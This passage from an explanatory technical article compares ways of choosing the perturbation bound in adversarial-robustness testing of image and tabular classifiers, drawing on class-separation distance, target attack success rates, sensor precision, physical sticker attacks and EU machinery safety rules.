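| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

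The boxing match is the closest of these cases to the usual test, because the attacker starts from a particular video. But the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of someone's television, each of which is far outside the usual L∞ ball. Spammers design their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Gilmer and colleagues also examine the example that papers on defences cite most often, in which tiny changes to a stop sign make a self-driving car fail to recognise it. An attacker who can reach the sign could instead cover it with a bag or knock it down. Either attack takes less skill than making those changes and works against every model. Designers of self-driving cars already have to deal with signs that have blown over or gone missing. It is therefore not obvious that a classifier is better if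 it resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less well.

They accept that an attacker may gain from a change that is harder to see, because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But that attacker can fall back on a more visible change if the subtle one fails, and an attacker has no reason to stay within 4/255 if nobody is looking at the input. A visibility bound therefore makes most sense when a person checks the same input as the model and can act on what they see, which is the case Redgrave and Czajka have in mind.

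They also point out that, whatever the bound, the usual test gives the attacker a random image from the dataset, while many real attackers can choose where to start. If a model's robust accuracy is 70% and the outcomes for different images are independent, trying ten images instead of one raises an attacker's chance of success from 30% to 97% at the same bound.

Gilmer and colleagues found the same basic rules in more than fifty papers. They criticise work that claims to improve security, but allow that there may be other good reasons to study small perturbations, such as learning how models generalise. A bound used for that purpose doesn't have to describe an attacker.

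### Half the distance between classes

A developer can also take the bound from the dataset. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, find the two closest inputs that belong to different classes and halve the distance between them:

α = ½ · min { μ(xᵢ, xⱼ) : yᵢ ≠ yⱼ }

One way to choose the bound is to take half the smallest distance between two inputs from different classes. This is the largest bound at which the balls around inputs from different classes don't overlap. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart in L∞, which gives a bound of 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual one.

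The rule doesn't give a safe bound for attacks on MNIST. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest L∞ distance of 0.737 between training digits of different classes, so the rule gives a bound of about 0.37, half that distance. But at only 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in more than a fifth of their attempts. The rule is based only on images in the dataset, and an attacker isn't limited to those. For CIFAR-10, the rule gives 0.106, slightly more than the 0.1 at which one of Sharif and colleagues' attacks left people unable to identify most of the images.

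Half the class distance is therefore an upper limit on the bound, because no classifier can get a perfect score on the dataset with a larger one. A bound below this limit may still be too large.

The ceiling also depends on a single pair of inputs. Yang and colleagues found a duplicated image with conflicting labels in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The distance between the two copies is zero, so the rule gives a bound of zero. Removing three faulty examples out of 73,257 raised the smallest distance to 0.094, which gives a bound of 0.047, or 12/255. Adding data can reduce the smallest distance but can't increase it, so the rule tends to give larger bounds for smaller datasets.

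Siedel and colleagues designed the rule for random corruption, where it is easier to defend. They add uniform random noise within the bound to each test input and compute

(accuracy with noise − accuracy without noise) / accuracy without noise

If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the result is −0.1, meaning that the model lost a tenth of its correct answers to noise. A good enough classifier need not lose any at this noise level, so they interpret the loss as avoidable. The ball may contain a few images that people would put in another class, but random noise will almost never produce one, whereas an attacker would search for them.

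### A target success rate

In some kinds of data nobody can say what a visible change is, such as a table of credit applications. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, choose the bound by how much damage it does to an ordinary model. They define

η(α) = 1 − (adversarial accuracy at α / accuracy on unaltered inputs)

Here η is the attack's success rate, not the step size of earlier sections. If a model is right on 90% of unaltered inputs and on 45% under attack, η is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5, so the attack overturns half of the correct answers. It is Siedel and colleagues' ratio with the sign reversed and an attack in place of noise. They fix the bound and measure the ratio, whereas Gerlach and colleagues fix the ratio and solve for the bound:

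1. Train an ordinary random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.
2. Guess a value of α and use an exact solver to find which test inputs have an adversarial example within it.
3. Compute η. If it is too high, lower α, and if it is too low, raise it.
4. Repeat until η is close to the target.

This means reading the robustness curve backwards, starting from a height and finding the bound. To save time, the program stores the smallest successful perturbation for each input and rechecks only the inputs that a new guess at the bound could affect.

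Gerlach and colleagues set the target at 10%. They wanted changes small enough to escape attack-detection software, and cite detection rates of up to 98% on tabular data. Across six datasets, the resulting L∞ bounds ranged from 0.06 for German credit records to 0.00015 for payment-fraud data, a factor of about 400. A single conventional bound for all six would have been either too easy or too hard for a model to withstand on some of them.

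The bound depends on the model as well as the data. On the larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees tended to give smaller bounds, while the number of trees made little difference. A later part of the same study gives a clearer picture of this dependence. The researchers trained new random forests, choosing settings such as tree depth for robustness as well as accuracy, and tested them at the bounds they had already picked. The last column applies their formula to the median accuracies:

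| Dataset | Bound | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.0033 | 85% | 84% | 1% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% | 70% | 4% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97% | 86% | 11% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 58% | 41% | 29% |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77% | 10% | 87% |

The bounds were meant to give about 10% every time. With the new forests, they gave from 1% to 87%, although the model type and the data were the same.

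This may not matter for an experiment that compares training methods, because a bound that does moderate damage to an ordinary model leaves room for the methods to differ, and the same α then applies to every method. Duhme and colleagues used a similar rule, with η set to two thirds, to match attacks across norms.

The rule would be close to useless as a safety requirement, because a weaker model gets an easier test. In the earlier example with five images for each model, the smallest minimum distance was 2/255 for model A and 5/255 for model B. With a target of 20%, the attack must succeed on one image in five, so A's bound is 2/255 and B's is 5/255. Both models then have a robust accuracy of 80% at their own bounds, even though B withstands perturbations more than twice as large before its first failure. Using one reference model for everybody removes this problem, but the requirement would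 still reflect the reference model more than any attacker.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) ties the bound to the model in another way. Its fine-tuning method perturbs embeddings with a single step of the fast gradient sign method. If the perturbed input has a lower loss than the original, the method divides the step size α by ten and tries again, up to a set number of times. A small enough step along the gradient's signs should raise the loss, so a lower loss means the step was too large for the gradient to predict its effect. The rule keeps the training step useful but doesn't account for how far an attacker could go.

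### Sensor precision

The remaining approach starts from the physical source of the change. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested setting the bound by the precision of the device that records the input. For example, a camera might round brightness to a whole number from 0 to 255. It stores a measurement of 100.4 as 100, but if the light raises the measurement by 0.2 to 100.6, it stores 101. A change of less than one level can therefore move the stored value by at most one level, so the recorded image stays within an L∞ distance of 1/255.

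This bound, 1/255, is an eighth of the CIFAR-10 standard but is still hard to withstand. Redgrave and Czajka tested ordinary networks at 1/255 under AutoAttack. One network's accuracy on bird photographs fell from 73.7% to 0.15%, and a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 37.5%. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack to 80.1%, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images much more for the birds. The best bird network at 1/255 reached 51.4% under attack and 60.7% on unaltered photographs, compared with 76.9% on unaltered photographs for the same design after ordinary training. All the robust networks were trained at 8/255, though, so a network trained for the smaller bound might lose less accuracy.

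A bound of 1/255 is easy to defend as a minimum, but it isn't a good estimate of a camera's total error, which in poor light can be much larger than the rounding error. Sensor error is also mostly random, so a worst-case test at the sensor's full error is stricter than ordinary use requires.

### What an attacker can physically change

An attacker's abilities often determine the shape of the permitted set as well as its size. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) notes that someone who alters a road sign can change the sign but not the background behind it, and that the changes must be large enough for a camera to register.

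Suppose the sign fills a square of 10×10 pixels in a 32×32 colour image. The attacker can alter 300 of the 3,072 values, and could change each by nearly the full range with black and white stickers. The perturbation's L∞ size is then close to 1, and its L2 length can approach √300, or 17.3, about 35 times RobustBench's L2 bound. The standard L∞ ball of 8/255 excludes all these stickers but includes faint changes to the sky and trees that the attacker cannot make. A better description would allow large changes inside the sign's outline and none outside it, which no single α can express.

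Small bounds are also less suitable for physical attacks, because a camera has to register the change. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains that faint perturbations that fool a model on a computer are less effective once printed and photographed. Attacks that work in the physical world often have obvious or even strange patterns, which some defences try to detect.

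This way of choosing a bound doesn't always give a useful number. A person who can put stickers on a stop sign can also cover it completely, and no classifier can read a covered sign. The developer then has to decide which of the attacker's options the classifier should handle and which to leave to the rest of the system, such as a map that records where the stop signs are. In other cases, the attacker faces a real limit. For example, Gilmer and colleagues mention earlier research on spam filters that had a realistic reason to restrict the number of changes to a message.

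### Safety regulation

The European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive requires a risk assessment, which Siedel and colleagues describe as combining the likelihood of a hazardous event with its severity. Robust accuracy at a bound measures neither. If a model scores 70% at 8/255, 30% of test inputs have a harmful perturbation within that bound, but the chance of encountering one depends on whether anyone is looking for it.

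For this reason Siedel and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to security specialists and measure errors under random noise, which can support an estimate of how often a machine will fail. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the noise matches the conditions where the machine operates, but they base their bound on the distance between classes, not on measurements of those conditions. They wrote in 2022 that a gap remained between the legal and technical requirements for safety-critical software and the methods available for assessing machine learning.
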